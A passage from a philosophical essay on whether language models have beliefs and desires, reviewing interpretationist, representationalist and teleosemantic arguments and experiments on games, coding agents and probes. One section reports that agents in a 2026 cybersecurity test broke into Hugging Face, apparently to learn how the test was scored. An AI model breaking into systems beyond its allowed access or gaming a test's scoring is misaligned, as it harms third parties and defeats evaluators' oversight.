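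Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson also start from behaviour. For Dennett, any system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and if doing so explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The second condition excludes thermometers. Davidson held that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words together, from the whole pattern of her behaviour. Neither philosopher requires any particular mechanism inside the system.

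Representationalists require an internal representation for belief, but they also consider its role in action. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, even Fodor thought that beliefs must play the right role in a larger system and generally can't be separated from desires. An internal state that represents the café as open, but guides behaviour under one wording of a prompt and not under another, would be a doubtful candidate for a belief.

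Goldstein and Levinstein give two convincing replies to the objection that language models cannot act because they only produce text. The first is that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can direct a robot to fetch a bag of crisps on request. The second is that they see no reason why a person whose whole life consisted of sending messages would lack beliefs and desires.

### Playing games for money

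Goldstein and Levinstein's first example of action in text comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In the trust game, a sender gives any part of a sum to a receiver, the experimenter typically triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Theory predicts that a purely self-interested sender will send nothing, because an equally self-interested receiver would keep it all. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports that people typically send about half.

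*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's choices in such games with those of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. The GPT-4 version was statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person. Where the chatbots differed from typical people, they tended to be more generous. Mei and colleagues estimated that the chatbots acted as if maximising an average of their own and their partner's payoffs.

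The role a model played first also affected its later choices. After playing as the responder in the ultimatum game, the older version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer. After playing as the proposer, the GPT-4 version asked for a smaller share as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But a strategic player changes her offer because she has changed her mind about what the other player will accept, and the experiment doesn't show that anything like this happened. The numbers earlier in the conversation might instead have influenced the later ones directly.

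An inferred goal can also fit some choices and fail on others. A sender who has $10 and gives equal weight to both players' payoffs would send all $10, because each dollar sent becomes three and the combined payoff rises from $10 to $30, however much the receiver returns. The three chatbots in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) sent only about half, as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for people. This doesn't refute Mei and colleagues' estimate, because the two studies didn't test all the same chatbots, but it is a reason to test an inferred goal on new choices.

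Newer models are not always good at these games. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) ran a tournament of a repeated trust game, in which players cooperate or defect each round. One simple program copied its opponent's last move, and another cooperated until its opponent defected, then defected in every later round. Only two of the models tested, Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini, outscored both programs. This is evidence about skill rather than desire, since a player can want to win and still play badly.

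*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), which prompted GPT-3.5 to act altruistically or selfishly, asked a more relevant question, whether a model pursues a goal or only reacts to the latest prompt. A short game can hardly answer this because the player seldom has to find another way to reach a goal after a setback.

### Coding agents

Software agents that write code often face setbacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a website from charging customers twice. The agent rewrites the payment page, but a test still shows two charges. It then searches the server's records, finds that a program is resending each payment, and fixes that program. The natural explanation is that the agent wanted to stop the double charge, first believed that the payment page was causing it, and changed its plan when it learned that the other program was. In Fodor's terms, P stayed the same while a new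 belief led to a different Q.

In their 2026 version, Goldstein and Levinstein treat such agents as striking new evidence. An interpretationist would say that the agent has beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention that it often writes down as a list of steps. The plans are much longer than those in the games or Haiku's plan for a rhyme. But Goldstein and Levinstein also have three reservations, which don't apply equally to the agents of late 2026.

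They observe that a user's prompt sets an agent's goals, so its desires are "parasitic on explicit instructions". But desires can come from other people's requests. A waiter wants to bring a customer soup because she ordered it, and we still call this a desire. The waiter takes orders because he has other desires, such as to earn a living. An agent might similarly follow instructions because of a general disposition to be helpful, which comes from training rather than from any user. Some agents now also act without waiting for a request. Fortune reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases proactively, using accounts that the user has connected. The user still sets the general purpose but doesn't have to specify each goal.

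Another reservation is that agents with no memory of earlier sessions don't build up lasting beliefs. But some agents now save notes and read them in later sessions. These notes may or may not be beliefs, but an agent that remembers a customer's address for a year and uses it whenever it is relevant behaves as though it had a lasting belief.

The remaining reservation comes from Raphaël Millière's *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025), which argues that current methods of training models to behave well produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, not a real ability to deliberate about norms. Goldstein and Levinstein add that training text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them. Conflicting influences don't by themselves rule out desires, since people on diets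 face them too. But we expect a person's priorities to stay the same when a request is reworded. Memory and initiative do little to answer this worry, because an agent could have both while its priorities still shifted with each new phrasing.

### Instability and role play

Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as different means to the same end. They associate this objection with Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), who in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* compare a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre.

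Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, it makes each answer fit the previous ones without settling on an object. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all the answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object, which wouldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the chatbot's character. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model never commits to any of them. They conclude that a chatbot has no true voice of its own and no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense.

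Their argument is about base models, which have had only the first phase of training, and they say it is unclear how well the argument applies to models with further training. They also acknowledge that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in notes hidden from the user. Models that reason before answering could write such notes in their reasoning, provided that the software keeps them for later turns.

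Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that comparing language models to actors undermines itself. When a character on stage sounds angry, part of the explanation is that a real actor intends to portray anger. If a model has no real beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a character. Shevlin considers the analogy of a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story usually makes sense though nobody planned it. He thinks this analogy fits base models quite well but not current assistants, which keep a consistent character, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. He suggests that these assistants may be "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

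Goldstein and Levinstein sketch two replies to the instability objection. One is that each conversation produces a different agent. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another instance discussing poetry has the opposite priorities. This reply works well for a long coding session, in which one goal explains hundreds of actions. It doesn't help with twenty questions, where the instability arises within a single conversation. It would also become empty if we could posit a new agent every time the behaviour changed.

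Their other reply is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. A model that agrees with people on both sides of an argument may be telling each of them what they want to hear, in which case its inconsistency is evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. If this is right, a model's answers should vary with what users want and not with details that no user cares about. But reordering the examples in a prompt can also change the answers, which is hard to explain this way because users have no reason to prefer one order to another.

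### Do models act on what they say they believe?

Recent experiments have measured how well models' decisions fit their beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, then asked them in a separate conversation what to do about the same patient. If the reported probability contains everything the model has to go on, its decision shouldn't provide any further information about whether the patient is ill:

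P(ill | report, decision) = P(ill | report)

For example, suppose a model reports a 30% probability of illness for each of a hundred patients but recommends treatment mainly for those who turn out to be ill. Its decisions then draw on information that its reports leave out. Yamin and colleagues also required that higher reported probabilities shift a model towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They found that models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

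Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked how probable something was, and others asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that for each yes-or-no decision

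logit P(yes) = *a* + *b* logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and *b* is positive. In other words, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some of the prompts described the same choice in different ways. Suppose a bet pays 2 points if a player is the werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. If *p* is the probability that he is, the bet is worth taking when

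2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/3

A model should therefore make the same choice whether it is told to act whenever the probability exceeds a third or told that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as a false accusation. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was a bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail.

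This is good evidence against the claim that the behaviour of capable models is too unstable to reveal beliefs, at least for single decisions. It is weaker evidence of desires, because many of the prompts specified what counted as a good outcome. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether a model acts on its beliefs when given a goal. An interpretationist would also want to know what the model pursues when it isn't given one.

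Smolin and Wilder's results also bear on whether each conversation is a different agent. They had two models of different ability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. But answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another. This suggests that instances of a model share tendencies in judgment but reach partly different views when they reason separately.

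### A gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for beliefs inside a model as it acted. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, find its way through a grid of squares, where it had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and moved left, right, up or down. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be, and a separate calculation inferred from its moves how much it valued being in each position. The gap between belief and action is

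(value of the best move, given the belief) − (value of the chosen move, given the belief)

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to being in a square where it should move right and 20% to being in one where it should move up. If the correct move is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has 0.2, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6. Okcu and colleagues compared moves that they forced the model to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning.

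| | Immediate move | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between belief and action | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probe identifies the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Inferred values predict the move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best ones given its estimated beliefs and values, even though its position became harder to read from its activations. In three examples, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly answered that the wall was there.

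The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values were poor predictors. They predicted moves correctly 29.2% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four moves. If those values were wrong, some of the model's apparent failures to act on its beliefs may not have been failures. The model is also far weaker than the best agents of late 2026.

More important for representationalists, Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning had more control over its choice of move than its activations did. When they replaced that reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the choice followed the new text. Editing the activations during reasoning had much less effect, although they contained information about the grid. If a belief must guide action, then part of what plays the role of belief in a reasoning model may be text that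 it has written for itself.

### Beliefs in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) treat written text as belief in this way, and they are much more confident than Goldstein and Levinstein that some AI systems have beliefs and desires. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences. Their main example is a group of agents from 2023 that ran on GPT-3.5 and lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans.

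Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. It is disposed to act in ways that would bring about a successful party if its stored observations were true, which is what Stalnaker's definitions require. An interpretationist would find its many conversations hard to explain without attributing to it the goal of a party. They think it also meets Fodor's three conditions, since its stored sentences are true or false, they affect what it does, and we can reason about its behaviour from their content. They also suggest that its language of thought is English.

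The argument is strongest for Stalnaker and the interpretationists. It is weaker for Fodor, whose third condition requires common-sense generalisations to be largely true of the agent, because a successful party is only one case. Whether a stored sentence has the right effects also depends on how the language model responds to it. If the agent read "the party is at five" but sent invitations for six whenever the prompt changed slightly, it would be wrong to call the sentence a belief. All the questions about instability therefore apply to language agents too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language models by themselves may not have stable enough desires to count as agents, but they think the surrounding software makes a large difference.

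They also say that a marionette has no beliefs, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. This helps with the worry that users set an agent's goals. A user would be like a puppeteer if they dictated every step, but not if they asked for a party and left the rest to the agent.

Suppose GPT-3.5 role-plays a party planner, working out what the planner would do next much as a novelist works out what a character would do. If GPT-3.5 has thoughts about the planner, then by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test the planner is a marionette, and any beliefs belong to the model. If GPT-3.5 has no thoughts, the planner passes the test, but its beliefs and desires then arise from a combination of mindless parts. That isn't absurd, since neurons don't have beliefs either, but it means that an argument for beliefs in the agent isn't automatically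 an argument for beliefs in the model.

### Explaining an attack by its motive

People now explain AI agents' behaviour by their motives even when much depends on getting the explanation right. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

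For an interpretationist, this motive is real if attributing it to the agents predicts their behaviour better than the alternatives do. Fodor argued further that common-sense psychology predicts human behaviour so well that beliefs and desires must really exist as inner causes, and Shevlin considers extending this argument to language models. The argument is weaker for models because they learn from an enormous amount of text about people who act on motives, which might explain why their behaviour fits the same pattern. Explaining behaviour after the event is also easier than predicting it correctly. Shanahan and colleagues could say that the agents were playing the part of hackers, although these researchers admit that the distinction between role-playing an action and performing it looks "a little moot" once an agent's behaviour has real effects.

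Investigators could test METR's explanation by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the platform and changing what the agents have reason to believe. In one version, the instructions would already explain the scoring. In another, the agents would learn that the platform holds the answers but nothing about the scoring. In both versions, most agents should lose interest in breaking in if they wanted to know how the test was scored, but they should still break in if they wanted the answers.

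## Why authors reach different verdicts

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has a complete mind, while Stoljar and Zhang conclude that it doesn't think. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute representations to language models but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. New experiments can resolve only part of this disagreement, because the authors also disagree about what counts as evidence of a mind and what it takes to have a belief.

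### Do the insides matter?

Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary conversation, such as someone asking ChatGPT for the capital of France and getting the answer "Paris". They treat it as a plain observation that ChatGPT understood the question and answered it. They then add general assumptions about how mental states are connected. To understand the question, ChatGPT must know what the words mean, and to know anything it must have beliefs. Answering is also an action, and a system that acts on beliefs presumably has desires. They thus infer a whole mind from one observation, without appealing to anything inside the system.

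Cappelen and Dever go further and claim that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To argue that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain has a "Chomsky module" that stores the rules of grammar. She talks by combining remembered phrases and shortcuts, without using the module. At quiet moments, the module checks some of her sentences and corrects the shortcuts. A scan of her brain as she spoke would show only the shortcuts, yet Cappelen and Dever say she is following the rules. They add that a linguist or a community of speakers could do the checking from outside her head. So, on their view, a researcher who finds no logical steps inside Claude can't conclude that it isn't reasoning.

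This works better for grammar than for inference. Suppose a pupil memorises the answers to a hundred logic problems, and a teacher who understands logic corrects her list. Her answers follow the rules of logic because of the teacher's corrections, but she hasn't inferred anything. Cappelen and Dever accept that someone can answer correctly from memory without reasoning, so they need a way to tell the two apart, and looking at internal processing is an obvious one.

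They argue against sufficiency on the grounds that researchers supply the labels. A researcher finds the image that most strongly activates one unit in an animal classifier, sees something like a dog's snout, and says that the unit detects snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the label "snout" comes from the researcher. Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle happened to form the shape of Argentina, it would not follow that she was thinking about Argentina.

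Cappelen and Dever are right that a label proves nothing by itself, but Goldstein and Levinstein can accept this, because their five conditions are meant to supply the theory needed to infer a representation from a pattern. Cappelen and Dever also allow that interpretability results might support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument. Interventions also test labels in a way that pictures can't. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal state labeled "Texas" in Haiku with the one labeled "California", the model's answer changed to Sacramento. By contrast, if some of a person's neurons formed the shape of Argentina, rearranging them into the shape of Brazil would presumably not make the person think of Brazil.

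Relying on behaviour alone has its own problem, which Yetman illustrates with a driver called Maha. She is driving home when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, which she has never driven to from there. She arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to lead to the school. If she had come home without them, she might still have had a perfect map but been stopped by roadworks. We therefore can't tell from her success or failure whether she had a map.

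Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede also want researchers to begin with behaviour, but for a different reason. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, they object to calling an internal state a belief because it meets a list of criteria for belief. Such a state might only be an acceptance, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense. Someone accepts a claim when she relies on it in deciding what to do, whether or not she believes it. An electrician who thinks a wire is probably dead will still treat it as live before touching it, though she might bet a pound that it is dead.

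Acceptances guide behaviour, cover many subjects and cohere to some extent, so a state could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards without being a belief. Unlike beliefs, which stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, acceptances vary with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, an investigator has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately. Friedman and Duede think current probes are much too coarse for this.

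Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Williams had found that, in planned rhymes like those in Haiku's couplets, a rhyme the model didn't choose could still affect how it wrote the line. Williams took this as evidence against the kind of commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind, and often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B open. The same finding about a system's internals can therefore count for or against an intention, depending on how the system behaves when its first plan fails.

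Friedman and Duede support their approach with an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying electric fish had applied electrical signals across the fish's whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools and the training, and using the resulting behaviour to guide the search inside the model. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, they expect interpretability to remain useful. They also think much of this work can go ahead without deciding whether models have mental states.

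Goldstein and Levinstein give more weight to internal evidence because we have "perfect internal access" to models but less behavioural evidence about them than about people. That phrase overstates our access, since researchers can read every number in an open-weight model but can't directly read what the numbers represent. Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance is a good one, and some results already fit it. For instance, Slocum and colleagues' probes classified false facts from a prompt as true, although the model often gave them up when challenged. The researchers needed both probes and conversation to discover this. The worry is therefore a reason to use both methods on the same state, but not a reason to give behaviour priority in general.

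### Words or the world?

A language model's internal state can have orderly effects and still be about nothing but words. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended this view in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and an octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It has never seen a tree or anything else they talk about. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't understand the description, because it has learned only which words tend to go together.

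A year later, Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words from their training data. Yetman points out that this could describe a model's task or its method. It is trivially true of the task, since every language model combines words according to their statistics. If it describes the method, it suggests that a model finds its answers in an enormous look-up table. Such a table fails on anything it doesn't contain, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. Yetman argues that models' success on unfamiliar Othello games and rotated colour spaces rules out this method in those cases.

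Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus and go through their conditions one at a time. The octopus carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what the islanders will say about the catapult. The story doesn't specify whether the octopus has an internal state for the catapult that affects its predictions, whether that state mirrors the catapult's structure, or whether any process of selection gave it the function of tracking catapults. They also think a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. This is a good reply to the claim that text could never be enough, but it doesn't show that any actual model has formed such hypotheses about catapults.

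Some philosophers hold that a state can represent cats only if it has the right causal connection to cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats do cause a model's states indirectly, because people see cats and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. A state also doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since falling air pressure causes both. They add that ruling out representation in text-only models would matter little, since many systems now take images as well. A determined sceptic could answer that a camera only supplies more numbers whose meaning is in question.

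Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the charge of parroting. They point out that people learn from statistical patterns too, and we don't conclude from this that people understand nothing. Their more important reply is that representing the world may help a system predict text, such as the next line of a physics textbook. Levinstein and Herrmann made a similar argument about tracking the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein take the experiments on internal states as evidence that training produces such representations.

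Cappelen and Dever think the octopus story sets far too high a standard. Bender and Koller say the octopus couldn't pick out what a word refers to if it were shown several candidates, but people often can't do this either. According to externalism, a widely held view, what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Someone can be completely wrong about who Gödel was and still refer to him by name. Cappelen and Dever argue that training on human writing connects a model to Gödel, Paris and whiskey in much the same way.

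The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. A person who repeats the name "Gödel" normally means to use it as others do, and that intention seems to help connect her to Gödel. Whether a language model has such intentions is part of the dispute. Cappelen and Dever would answer that we already know ChatGPT can talk about Paris, and that any good theory of reference has to explain how.

Cappelen and Dever use externalism in a similar way against Murray Shanahan's claim that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can update them on evidence from that world. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT about a bag with 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. The user draws a marble, and ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that it is red. When the user says that the marble is small, ChatGPT lowers its confidence to 0%. Cappelen and Dever argue that this can count as evidence from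 the world even though the model has received only more text, because being told something is one way of getting evidence about it, and people learn a great deal about the world this way.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) take the direct route that Cappelen and Dever think unnecessary. They distinguish several senses of "grounding" and argue that only one matters here, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. They set out conditions for this connection and conclude that at least some language models meet them.

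Sceptics can draw a more precise argument from teleosemantics, the theory that content depends on function. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the theory with monkeys that have different alarm calls for different predators. They run up trees when they hear the call for leopards, look up when they hear the one for eagles, and look down when they hear the one for snakes. A call's content depends on the conditions in which the hearers' response would help them survive. Running up a tree helps when a leopard is nearby, so the leopard call is true if a leopard is nearby.

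During the first phase of a language model's training, later layers use a state successfully if the prediction matches the next word of the text, whether or not the text is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, therefore argues that the states of such a model represent statistics about which words occur together. Further training then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. If raters wrongly believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, they will reward a model for saying so, and the state behind its answer will have done what training selected it to do. That state seems to have the function of tracking what people think about lightning.

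Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a related objection to Mollo and Millière. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that evolution shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. A language model's selection history is instead connected to the world through human raters.

However, borrowing is not obviously a defect. Cappelen and Dever describe Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She has never detected a quark, and her thought is about quarks because she learned the word from people who knew physics. If borrowed content is good enough for her belief, Cojocariu needs a further reason to reject it for a model. The argument about raters also applies less well to training on tasks that a computer can check. A program passes or fails its tests whatever anyone believes about it, so a state that helps a model write working programs plausibly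 has the function of tracking how programs behave.

Whether a model's states are about words or the world affects whether it satisfies Fodor's condition, because the same behaviour can be reasonable given one content and pointless given another. The fact that people often write "umbrella" near "rain" is a reason to write "umbrella" but not to take one. If a system only continues texts, we can explain everything it does by supposing that its states are about words. This is harder with an agent that repairs a payment system, because its success depends on what the software does. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system could understand things relevant to the world even if its states weren't directed at the world. A reader could therefore accept the paper's account of content without concluding that models are less capable.

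### Whose states are they?

Yetman argues that language models have representations, without claiming that the models have beliefs. On this account, a system represents a feature if: (1) an internal state carries information about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) doing so enables it to behave robustly towards the feature (small changes in circumstances don't upset its behaviour); and (4) the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient and doesn't insist that each is necessary.

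The first condition is about mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible values of *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) measures how widely it spreads once we know *Y*. If *X* is whether there is a fire and *Y* is whether there is smoke, learning *Y* narrows the possibilities for *X*, so the difference *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) is positive. It is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent. Requiring only a positive difference is much weaker than Dretske's requirement, which allows no exceptions.

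Yetman means "sub-personal" representations, which belong to some part of a system's processing and need not be available to the person or creature as a whole. Human vision uses many of them. When a woman reaches for a cup, her visual system works out how far away it is by comparing the slightly different images in her two eyes. States in her brain carry information about this difference and help guide her hand, but she has no beliefs about it. She can't report the difference or combine it with what she knows about optics, and if an optician told her that her brain had measured it wrongly, the measurement wouldn't change.

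A belief belongs to the whole person, who can use it for almost any purpose. If the woman believes that the cup is hot, she can warn a friend, wait before drinking, or infer that somebody has just made tea. A state inside a language model could meet all of Yetman's conditions and still be more like the comparison between her eyes than like her belief about the cup. Yetman accepts this and leaves open whether the representations are beliefs, and even whether they are about the world or only about text.

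The example is also a problem for Goldstein and Levinstein's use of Fodor's condition. If every mental representation had to take part in folk patterns of reasoning, the states that compare the two images would not be mental representations, and vision scientists would be wrong to call them that. It seems better to treat the condition as a requirement on beliefs, as Fodor did. Goldstein and Levinstein's first verdict would then be easier to defend, but it would do less to show that models have minds.

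Another question is which system would have the beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say they mainly ask about representation in language models but about action in the chatbots that developers build from them. This is natural, since the network has the activations and the chatbot holds the conversations. But a representation in one system and a disposition to act in another are not automatically enough for a belief. A captain steering a ship has no belief about a reef marked on a chart until that information reaches her. Similarly, a chatbot has a belief only if the state in the network guides what the chatbot does across its conversation, which requires separate evidence.

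### How much is enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions come in degrees, so even a Roomba may satisfy some of them a little. When it bumps into a chair, a sensor registers the contact and makes it turn, so it has a state that carries information and affects its behaviour. One could say that it wants to clean the floor and believes something is in the way.

Language models surely satisfy the conditions to a higher degree than a Roomba does, but that doesn't show that they satisfy them well enough, just as a cat is much heavier than a mouse without being heavy. Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that models have "robust" representations seems to need a separate standard. So does the answer in *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), a report on Goldstein's work in the University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin. It begins "No, not yet", as though there were a threshold that models might one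 day cross.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the difficulty of drawing this line the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. On a very detailed theory of belief, this discomfort is part of what a belief is, so a system without it has no beliefs. On a very broad theory, anything that makes simple assertions has beliefs, including basic chatbots. Nearly everyone would reject both extremes. The disputes are about systems that match or surpass people on some tasks but make strange mistakes on others, and theories of belief differ on which mistakes matter.

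Sceptics often appeal to such mistakes. If a student did well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we would suspect that she had memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this is sometimes the right conclusion about a model, but a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of individual letters. The problem then lies more in the input than in the reasoning.

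Other failures resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his son is injured. A surgeon refuses to operate, saying "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the mother had died. People make a similar slip when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answering "two" and forgetting that it was Noah.

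Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. Aliens with perfect memories could use the same argument to conclude that we have no minds, because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago. Small children make things up, wander off in the middle of a conversation, and cry because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

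This is a good answer to anyone who demands accuracy, but Fodor's condition requires something else. A child who won't answer a question because her imaginary friend has forbidden it is still acting on her beliefs and desires, however odd. Her other beliefs can also explain many of her mistakes. Mistakes count against belief when they make no sense given anything else the system seems to believe or want, such as when its answer changes with the order of the examples in a prompt. Even these mistakes must be common before they count for much, since people have lapses too.

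So the condition probably has no threshold that can be stated as a percentage, but that doesn't mean every system meets it a little. We can ask whether explaining a system's behaviour by the contents of its states predicts new cases better than the best simple alternative. With a basic Roomba it doesn't, because we can already predict what it will do from the rule that it turns when something presses its bumper. With a language model, the alternative would be a list of learned associations. The comparison will leave borderline cases, and a model may pass it for one subject and fail it for another. That would not be very strange, since we also hesitate to say that a student believes Newton's law if she can recite it but never applies it.

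Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more radical possibility. Language models may differ so much from other minds that our present concepts don't determine whether the models have beliefs. It might then be more useful to ask how we should revise those concepts, though the two authors don't pursue this.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is incomplete, verdicts depend largely on what authors assume in the meantime. Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to start by taking ordinary attributions of belief to chatbots seriously. They borrow Stevan Harnad's example of a woman who has corresponded with a pen pal for a lifetime. She would be sure he had a mind, even though they had never met. If he turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary for her to change her view for that reason alone.

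Grzankowski and colleagues regard everyday attributions of belief only as evidence that further information can outweigh. People can be badly wrong, as some were about ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. But Grzankowski and colleagues think that a scientific account of belief should try to fit everyday usage and needs a reason to depart from it. They compare the concept of belief with that of a plant. Biologists discovered that kelp isn't a plant, but they would have been wrong to choose a definition that excluded half of what everyone calls plants.

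Many sceptics argue that we don't need beliefs to explain what a model does, because it "just predicts the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such an explanation must both compete with the one in terms of beliefs and be better. Often the two don't compete. A system could predict what comes after "2 + 2 =" by doing arithmetic, and we can explain what people do by the activity of their neurons without denying that they have beliefs. The simpler explanation isn't always better, either. Any output can be explained as the result of multiplying matrices, so this explanation doesn't help us predict what a model will do next. Cappelen and Dever also object to the word "just", pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also money.

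These are good replies to quick dismissals, but they don't make everyday attribution strong evidence. How much it should move us depends on how likely people would be to attribute beliefs to chatbots if chatbots had none:

odds after = odds before × P(attribution | beliefs) / P(attribution | no beliefs)

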